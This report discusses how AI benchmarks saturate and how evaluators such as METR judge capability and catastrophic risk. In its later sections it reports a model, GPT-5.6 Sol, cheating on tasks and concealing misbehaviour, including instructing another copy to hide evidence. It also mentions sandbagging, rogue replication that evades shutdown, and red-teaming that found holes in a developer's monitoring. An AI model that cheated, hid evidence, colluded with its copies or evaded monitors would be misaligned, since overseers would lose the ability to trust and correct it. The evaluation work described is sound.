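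Scores on FrontierMath rose after its errors were corrected, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI that appear in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This is to be expected if the errors had lowered most models' scores. The errors may also have distorted earlier estimates of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based its conclusion on the problems that models had solved at least once in many runs. Some problems that seemed out of reach were probably just faulty.

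OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, according to a table in OpenAI's launch announcement that Vellum, a software company, reproduced. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 of 43 problems that are private, so 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of those 41.

Solving 40 of 41 problems supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that Astra would solve at least 89% of similar problems, but it doesn't provide an estimate for harder ones. The result also suggests that the corrections worked, because at most one of the 41 problems can still have a fault that prevents a correct answer, unless Astra happened to match a wrong stored answer.

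OpenAI's access to the problems is another possible concern. The company funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. It later removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of those 20 should remain. Astra missed only one problem overall, so it missed at most one of these, and OpenAI's access can't explain the score.

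### Two results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize measures whether a model finishes and how many actions it needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

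| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the test is saturated. The scores at all six settings are within 3.2 points of each other, and the highest score doesn't come from the greatest effort. With the Standard scaffold, the scores range over 45 points and mostly rise with effort, so the test could still show that a later model is better than Astra.

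Astra probably scores lower because it loses most of its reasoning between requests and has to rely on its notes. The games are the same, so the lower score doesn't mean that they are too hard for it. The Standard result partly measures how well a model takes notes, but it is still the better figure for comparing developers' models under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own features could achieve.

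OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

Mixing results from the two scaffolds exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, on which Astra scored at most 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result on its leaderboard and labels the conditions.

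The number of actions used can still show improvement from one model to the next when their percentage scores are at or near 100%. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Claims and replacement tests

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". ARC Prize's report says that Astra meets the standard set by the test, but that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human). The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

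| Test | What the result shows | What remains unknown | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | The model can attack small, weakly defended networks | Whether it could attack well-defended ones | Simulated networks with active defences, in development |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (Epoch AI) | The model solves nearly all problems of this difficulty | How the model does on harder problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
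| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | The model learns new games with fewer actions than most people | How it does on open-ended tasks | Not yet decided |

AISI's conclusion is the most useful for judging risk because it describes what the model can attack and under what conditions. Readers can't learn much from a score of 97.6% unless they know what the problems were like.

Epoch AI already has a replacement, FrontierMath Erdős, that models are far from completing. In May, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argued that new tests must give up at least one of four features: being text only, taking little time, being easy to grade, and containing problems on which human experts still do better. FrontierMath Erdős gives up the last, because its 68 problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, were still unsolved in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to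 prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

Checking proofs in Lean removes the risk of a wrong stored answer, although the formal version of a problem could still differ from what Erdős meant. The highest achievable score may still be below 100%, because nobody knows whether all 68 problems can be solved with current mathematics. A test on which the strongest model solves two problems can hardly distinguish between weaker models.

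Older tests remain useful for comparing models. In July 2026, AISI used its narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed models. It found that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind.

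## Extending the range with longer tasks and other scales

METR extended its own test on 20 November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. METR estimates that the new tasks (TH2) would take people far longer than the original ones. Some are also more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

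### Tasks that need judgment

In one of the new tasks, models designed an AI evaluation and METR's researchers scored it. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no evaluation was useful, unless an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use.

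Tasks like these leave plenty of room to measure stronger models, but experts have to grade every attempt. At half an hour per run, grading one model's 1,368 runs on a suite the size of TH1.1 would take 684 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Lee notes that people may also disagree about whether someone has done a real job well.

Such grades are also hard to turn into a trend. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year shows improvement, but the labels don't measure how much, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

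Leaving these tasks out would make the test easier to run but could make its results misleading. In follow-up work, METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, while METR's curve for the older Claude Opus 4.6 predicts at least 66% at those lengths. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, so the gap is only suggestive. A suite with 100-hour tasks that a program can score would still measure only that kind of work.

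### What longer tasks add

Model B, from the earlier worked example, solved 46 of 50 tasks of up to 16 hours. Suppose the evaluator adds ten tasks at each of 32, 64 and 128 hours, and the model solves six, four and two of them. These results are close to what the model's original curve predicted.

| Test | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Human time to complete every task once |
|---|---|---|---|
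| 50 tasks, up to 16 hours | 45 hours | 16 hours to no upper limit | 310 hours |
| 80 tasks, up to 128 hours | 44 hours | 27 to 86 hours | 2,550 hours |

The estimate hardly changes, but it now has an upper limit, because the model has failed enough of the long tasks to rule out a much longer horizon. The lower limit also rises from 16 hours to 27. Adding 30 more 16-hour tasks would have been much cheaper but would not have shown where the curve falls to 50%.

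METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect on a smaller scale. On METR's first suite, the model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR considered the upper limit of more than 20 hours likely to be noise from limited data. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which implies a very flat curve, with a slope of about 0.6.

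When METR moved to the TH1.1 suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose only 11%, to 320 minutes, but its interval narrowed to 170–729 minutes. The table compares the two suites, using METR's figures from before the March correction.

| Model | Horizon on first suite (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Upper ÷ lower limit, first suite | Upper ÷ lower limit, TH1.1 |
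|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 11.5 | 4.3 |

Only Opus 4.5's estimate became much more precise, because it was the only one of these models near the top of the first suite. GPT-5's interval is as wide as before, even though its estimate rose by more than half.

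The narrower interval for Opus 4.5 also does not reflect errors in estimated task lengths, which METR relied on more as it added long tasks. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 long tasks in the first suite (43%), but for only five of the 31 in TH1.1 (16%).

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a test grows to include longer tasks. One useful plot would compare each task's estimated human time with its difficulty for models. If the new tasks are much easier for models than the trend from shorter tasks predicts, their estimated times may be too long, or difficulty may really level off as tasks get longer. Timing a few people on the new tasks would help distinguish these explanations. The November update has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

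### Separating new tasks from new software

A new suite can change a model's horizon even if the model stays the same. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It changed only the definition of 27 revised tasks, only the human time for 13, and both for 13. More than half of the resulting 228 tasks were new or revised.

METR also replaced Vivaria, the testing software it had built in 2023, with Inspect. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the changed tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, so switching software lowered it by 7%. Changing the tasks then raised it by 19%, to 320 minutes.

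This way of dividing the change is less convincing for o3. When METR switched from Vivaria to Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the old tasks but rose from 116 to 119 on the new ones. The apparent effect of the software therefore depends on which tasks METR uses. Random variation between runs is part of the reason, and METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to this variation and to the new tasks.

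The software may still have had some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and METR suspects that these models were sensitive to its scaffold and prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon with Inspect (164 minutes) than with Vivaria (122 minutes). Differences this large would matter to anyone ranking models using results from two evaluators that run the same tasks on different software.

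With the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. Replacing the tasks could therefore make growth that had looked steady appear to speed up.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR tested only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1 and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Some older models were no longer available, and others would have needed major scaffold changes. METR also skipped models that were far behind the best when they came out.

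METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. Government statisticians face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They usually calculate the old and new versions for the same period and use the overlap to join them. Similarly, METR published both sets of estimates for the models it retested. The same approach would work for TH2, as long as enough older models remain available.

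The way an evaluator chooses new tasks can also bias the results. If it writes 100 long tasks and keeps only the 30 that current models fail, those tasks will tend to be unusually hard for their length, and every measured horizon will be too short. The tasks added to TH1.1 seem to have avoided this problem. They were HCAST tasks that passed METR's quality checks after the first paper, and METR removed or revised other tasks mainly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat.

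### Why long tasks are slow and expensive to add

Most of the tasks that determined METR's original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report. Timing one person on a task twice as long costs twice as much. In the worked example, completing each of the ten 32-hour tasks once takes 320 hours, more than all 50 shorter tasks combined.

Suppose the evaluator wants times from three successful human attempts at each task and pays an assumed $100 an hour. If every attempt succeeded, the original 50 tasks would take 930 hours and cost $93,000, and the 30 longer ones would take 6,720 hours and cost $672,000. If half the attempts at the longer tasks failed after taking as long as the successful ones, the cost of those tasks would double.

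That money would keep the tests ahead of models for only a year if horizons double every four months, because going from 16 to 128 hours covers three doublings. The next three task lengths (256, 512 and 1,024 hours) would cost eight times as much, or about $5.4 million. If an evaluator timed people on every task, its costs would therefore grow about as fast as the horizons it measures.

A 128-hour task also takes a specialist more than three weeks of full-time work, and few can take that much time off from their jobs. The evaluator can't use the results until the specialists finish. Running the models is more expensive too, because longer tasks need more tokens.

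The meaning of "human time" is also less clear for such long tasks. METR times newcomers, but someone who spends a month on a project is familiar with it by the end. People also think about their work away from the computer, so two contractors could record quite different hours for the same month of progress.

Longer tasks are harder to write because a program has to be able to check the result, and a month-long project usually has many acceptable outcomes. Lee points out that the project's goals may also change along the way. A simple check, such as whether code runs fast enough, is easier to automate but may miss most of what a user would care about. A complicated check takes longer to write and gives models more opportunities to cheat.

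The cheapest way to add longer tasks is to estimate their lengths without timing anyone, as METR did for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. An evaluator could improve these estimates by timing people on a random sample of the tasks. If the sampled tasks took 30% less time than estimated, the evaluator could reduce the other estimates by 30%. But if the errors were as large as those METR found in its researchers' estimates, a sample of six tasks would leave the average correction uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction (at the 80% level).

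Evaluators can also divide a long task into parts and time a different person on each. This takes less calendar time and makes it easier to find people. But the total leaves out the work of fitting the parts together, and a project that is easy to divide isn't a long task under METR's definition. The method works best when the parts depend on each other but each person can build on finished earlier parts.

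### Linking tests through shared models

An evaluator can avoid timing people altogether by placing models on a scale built from many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale. A simple way to build one uses a formula much like METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. The evaluator estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from the table of scores, whereas METR sets difficulty in advance. It uses the models scored on more than one test to put the tests on the same scale.

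For example, suppose α is 1 for two tests. Model X scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, whose logarithms are 2.20 and −1.39, so the hard test is 3.59 units more difficult. Model Y scores 100% on the easy test, which shows that it is very capable but not how far ahead of Model X it is. On the hard test it scores 60%. The logarithm of its odds there is 0.41, which places it 1.80 units above Model X.

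In practice, α differs between tests, so the evaluator has to estimate it too. This requires several models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. If every model that passed the easy test scored zero on the hard one, the evaluator couldn't tell how much harder the hard test is.

An index can extend its range each time someone publishes a harder test. It still has a ceiling, because if a model scored nearly 100% on every test in the collection, there would be no clear upper limit on its estimated ability. Linking tests also adds uncertainty. A model from 2019 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, so the comparison passes through a chain of several tests and the models in between. If the chain has five links with independent errors of equal size, the combined error is about 2.2 times that of a single link.

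One advantage of the ECI is that a developer can run standard tests on models it has not released. In November 2026, METR published a separate study of AI research at Anthropic that used the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on that study, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on both public and internal models. METR could not have made it with TH1.1 if the internal models were above TH1.1's ceiling.

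An index made mostly of mathematics and programming tests could rise quickly without similar gains elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields. Both are good targets for training because answers are easy to check automatically. Progress on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, did not accelerate. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of data for that test from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

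### What is lost without human hours

Readers can infer from a 12-hour horizon roughly what kind of task a model can do, but they can't interpret a difference of ten index points this way until someone connects it to tasks. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Such a unit is needed to say that progress is speeding up. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but it can't show how much better.

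This objection is partly right mathematically. If an evaluator stretches the upper end of an index and changes the formula to match, the new version predicts exactly the same test scores. METR's formula, for example, can express capability as the horizon h or as log h. When h doubles every four months, log h rises in a straight line, so progress looks explosive on the first scale and steady on the second. Evaluators can't tell from the models' results which scale is right.

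The finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed therefore assumes that an ECI point represents about the same improvement at the levels models reached before October 2025 as at the levels they reached afterward. A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss than a gradual one, because removing it would require stretching the scale at just the level that models had reached on that date. Measuring progress in hours doesn't solve the problem either, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase in the time horizon is a much bigger improvement at some lengths than at others.

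An index is still useful when an evaluator only needs to rank models. If the evaluator has already studied one model closely and a new one scores lower on a broad set of relevant tests, the new model is probably less capable in those areas. It is harder to use an index to decide whether a model has passed a safety threshold that refers to tasks that take a person a week.

Cost is another possible unit. If two models solve the same 16-hour tasks, but one needs $400 of computing per task and the other $40, cost separates them even though both have reached the test's ceiling. The evaluator can also compare both figures with the $1,600 it would cost to hire a person at $100 an hour. However, a price cut would look like progress even if the model had not changed, and a cheaper model may be no better at harder tasks. Counting tokens avoids the effect of price changes, but tokens cost more to produce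 in some models than in others.

Some analysts convert index scores back into hours. They fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon for models that have both, then use the line to estimate a newer model's horizon from its score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Part of the overestimate comes from the difference between tests and real work, so even a perfect conversion would not remove it.

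The conversion also brings back the problem the index was meant to avoid. Suppose that doubling the horizon every five index points best fits the models with known horizons, but doubling it every six points fits almost as well. For a model ten points above one with a 12-hour horizon, the two rules give 48 and 38 hours. For a model thirty points above it, they give 768 and 384 hours.

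## Judging risk when the test gives no upper limit

People deciding whether to release a model often want to know whether it is too weak to cause a particular harm. To conclude that it is, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the model's ability. Suppose a harm would require a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours. A model with a horizon of at most 20 hours is too weak to cause it. But a test at its measurement ceiling can show only a lower limit, such as 16 hours, so the model's actual horizon could still be 100 hours or more.

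Upper limits are harder to establish than lower ones, even on a test with plenty of difficult tasks. Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it. A failure may mean that it can't, but the model may also have run out of tokens, had an unsuitable scaffold, been given a broken task or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). An evaluator has to rule out these explanations before treating failures as evidence of weakness.

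### The margin METR had in 2025

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it could still base its risk assessment on tasks the model failed, because the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the suite had many longer tasks. METR found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either of two developments it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. The first is the automation of AI research and development, meaning that AI speeds up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and evade attempts to shut them down.

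METR made the same kind of argument in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months, using a range of plausible growth rates and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model about 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours.

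METR judged that even a 50% horizon of 20 hours would be too short for either precursor. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so models would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks and people would have to check the results. If checking takes a share r of the time the work would have taken without AI, the speed-up can't exceed 1/r. METR expected that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it without AI, at least in some areas, which would rule out a tenfold speed-up there.

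METR also treated its test results as a rough upper limit on what models could do in the real world. Earlier agents had solved many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR varied its analysis to see whether it had greatly underestimated Codex-Max, and none of the results came close to 20 hours. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also combined the best result that any model had achieved on each task, which gave a horizon of about 10 hours. That figure is biased upwards because METR selected the luckiest model on each task after the fact, but it suggests that the suite could register a much stronger model than Codex-Max.

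The argument still depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities in the model, had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had written that a similar "assurance checklist" increased its confidence in the GPT-5 results, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

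By March 2026, METR was testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which its best estimate was at least 16 hours. This exceeded the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as a worst case about four months earlier. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so the result did not refute it.

### The risk conclusion on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had no robust time horizon to project for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR nevertheless concluded in June 2026 that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy.

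METR believed that Sol's abilities on software and R&D tasks were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", based on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's conclusion about risk also depends on the unstated assumption that other leading models could not fully automate AI R&D. That was reasonable in June, because developers already used those models heavily and still relied on human researchers.

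Comparing Sol with models whose effects people had already seen replaces an absolute upper limit with a relative one. METR didn't need to know Sol's horizon in hours if it could show that Sol was about as capable as those models. But a relative limit also requires a test on which a much stronger model would have scored differently.

OpenAI's benchmark scores could help show whether Sol is far ahead of its rivals only if the benchmarks were not saturated. Suppose METR initially gives a 10% chance that Sol is far ahead. On a nearly saturated test, a far stronger model would certainly get a near-perfect score, but an ordinary leading model might also get one 80% of the time. That score would raise the chance only from 10% to 12%. On a harder test, suppose an ordinary leading model has an 80% chance of scoring about the same as its rivals, while a far stronger model has only a 10% chance. A score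 level with the rivals would then lower the chance from 10% to 1.4%.

METR's summary does not name the benchmarks, so readers can't tell which case applies. OpenAI also chose what to share. Cheating matters less on those benchmarks than on METR's own tests. Undetected cheating would raise Sol's scores, so if they still look ordinary, that is good evidence that the model isn't far ahead. However, an unsuitable scaffold could make a strong model look ordinary, as Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

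The trend is weaker evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1 in August 2025, about ten and a half months before METR published its results for Sol. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a typical successor would have reached about 11 hours by then. At the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024, it would have reached 44 hours, more than twice the 20 hours that METR had argued was safe in 2025. The trend alone therefore could not show that the earlier margin still held.

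A trend also describes the typical new model, but evaluators test a model partly to find out whether it is typical. METR measured Codex-Max, confirmed that it was on trend, and then projected the trend forward. For Sol, METR used the trend in place of a reliable measurement, so that part of the argument could not have shown whether Sol departed from the trend.

The two reasons are stronger together than either is alone, because the benchmark scores could have revealed a sudden advance. Both fail if a developer makes such an advance and its other benchmarks are also saturated. METR's Codex-Max report named algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power as possible causes. The conclusion on Sol was probably right, but the published argument supports it much less firmly than the measured margin supported the conclusion on GPT-5.

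As it becomes harder to argue that a model is incapable of catastrophic harm, risk judgments depend more on whether the model would try to cause harm and whether its developer would notice. METR focused its tests of Sol on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models. But it also saw the model cheat, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to instruct another copy to hide evidence. METR was reassured that these problems were overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones.

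This inference has a weakness, since the number of incidents OpenAI missed can't be determined from the ones it found. METR partly acknowledges this, saying that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to evade detection. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because that would require deep access to the developer's systems.

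### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR obtained deeper access at Anthropic, but used it to study the pace of research rather than monitoring. Between August and October 2026, it investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might limit further acceleration. It published the findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

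The approach partly avoids the problem of a test's ceiling because METR looked for an actual speed-up in research, rather than inferring from test tasks whether a model could produce one. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, records of code written and spending on AI agents. According to thezvi, METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

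METR's clearest public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace has roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That range is slightly wider than the index's interval and is a judgment by METR's staff, who also had to consider whether the index measures the right thing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

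Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi, who also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An evaluator who assumed in late 2025 that the earlier pace would continue would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's progress, and would have seen less of the error by looking only at public models.

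METR had to rely more on judgment to attribute the acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out other causes, such as better research ideas or more staff. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR concluded that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. It also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

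Surveys of how much AI speeds up people's work are hard to interpret. In informal polls and interviews covered by The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR (2026), discussing such surveys, cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, overall progress could speed up by much less. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the overall pace would only about double.

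*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report's opening pages, lists errors that METR says could push its estimate either way. The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. It could be too low because some growth rates rose again recently, or because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

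The assessment also bears on the earlier conclusion about Sol. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. If that was still true in October with Anthropic's strongest internal models, Sol was very unlikely to have been able to fully automate AI R&D in June, unless it was well ahead of them. But that conclusion left a lot open, since the assessment suggests that AI can double a company's pace of progress long before it automates research completely.

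METR found no upper limit for future models. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### When an estimate falls near a threshold

METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why the upper end of an estimate matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

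In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

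An estimate of 1.97 doesn't establish that the true value is below 2 unless its uncertainty is very small. The later AECI interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of 2, so it doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 2. Whether the developer must act then depends on what the safety policy requires to be proved. The developer can wait if the policy requires action only once evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, but it must act now if the policy requires action unless the developer can show an upper limit below the threshold. A policy that refers only to "crossing" the threshold doesn't specify which standard applies.

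Anthropic had made a weaker case in its February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated R&D. The staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that R&D could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

### What the access terms allow METR to publish

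Developers give METR confidential information on condition that they have some control over what it publishes, though the terms have differed between projects. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the passages that Anthropic planned to remove and judged the redactions justified on balance. For its later Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

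The two evaluations discussed here gave the developers different powers:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | AI R&D at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's control | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block risk conclusions based on non-public information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could publish regardless | Parts based only on information that is now public | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
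| Effect on the published version | METR made no changes that it considered problematic | METR freely stated its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them |

OpenAI's review of the Sol post was more limited than the contract allowed. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not try to approve conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It defends the arrangement by arguing that developers should be able to share technical details privately, and that they can reasonably check that a report doesn't reveal any by accident.

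But a developer's power to block conclusions can affect a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator might soften a passage in advance to avoid a dispute that could lead it to lose future access. METR reports no such pressure, but readers cannot check this. METR warns that the Sol evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

METR's right to disclose that Anthropic redacted evidence addresses part of this problem, because readers know that evidence is missing and that the conclusions depend on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

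According to thezvi, the missing evidence includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need it to judge how much faster Anthropic's progress might become. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

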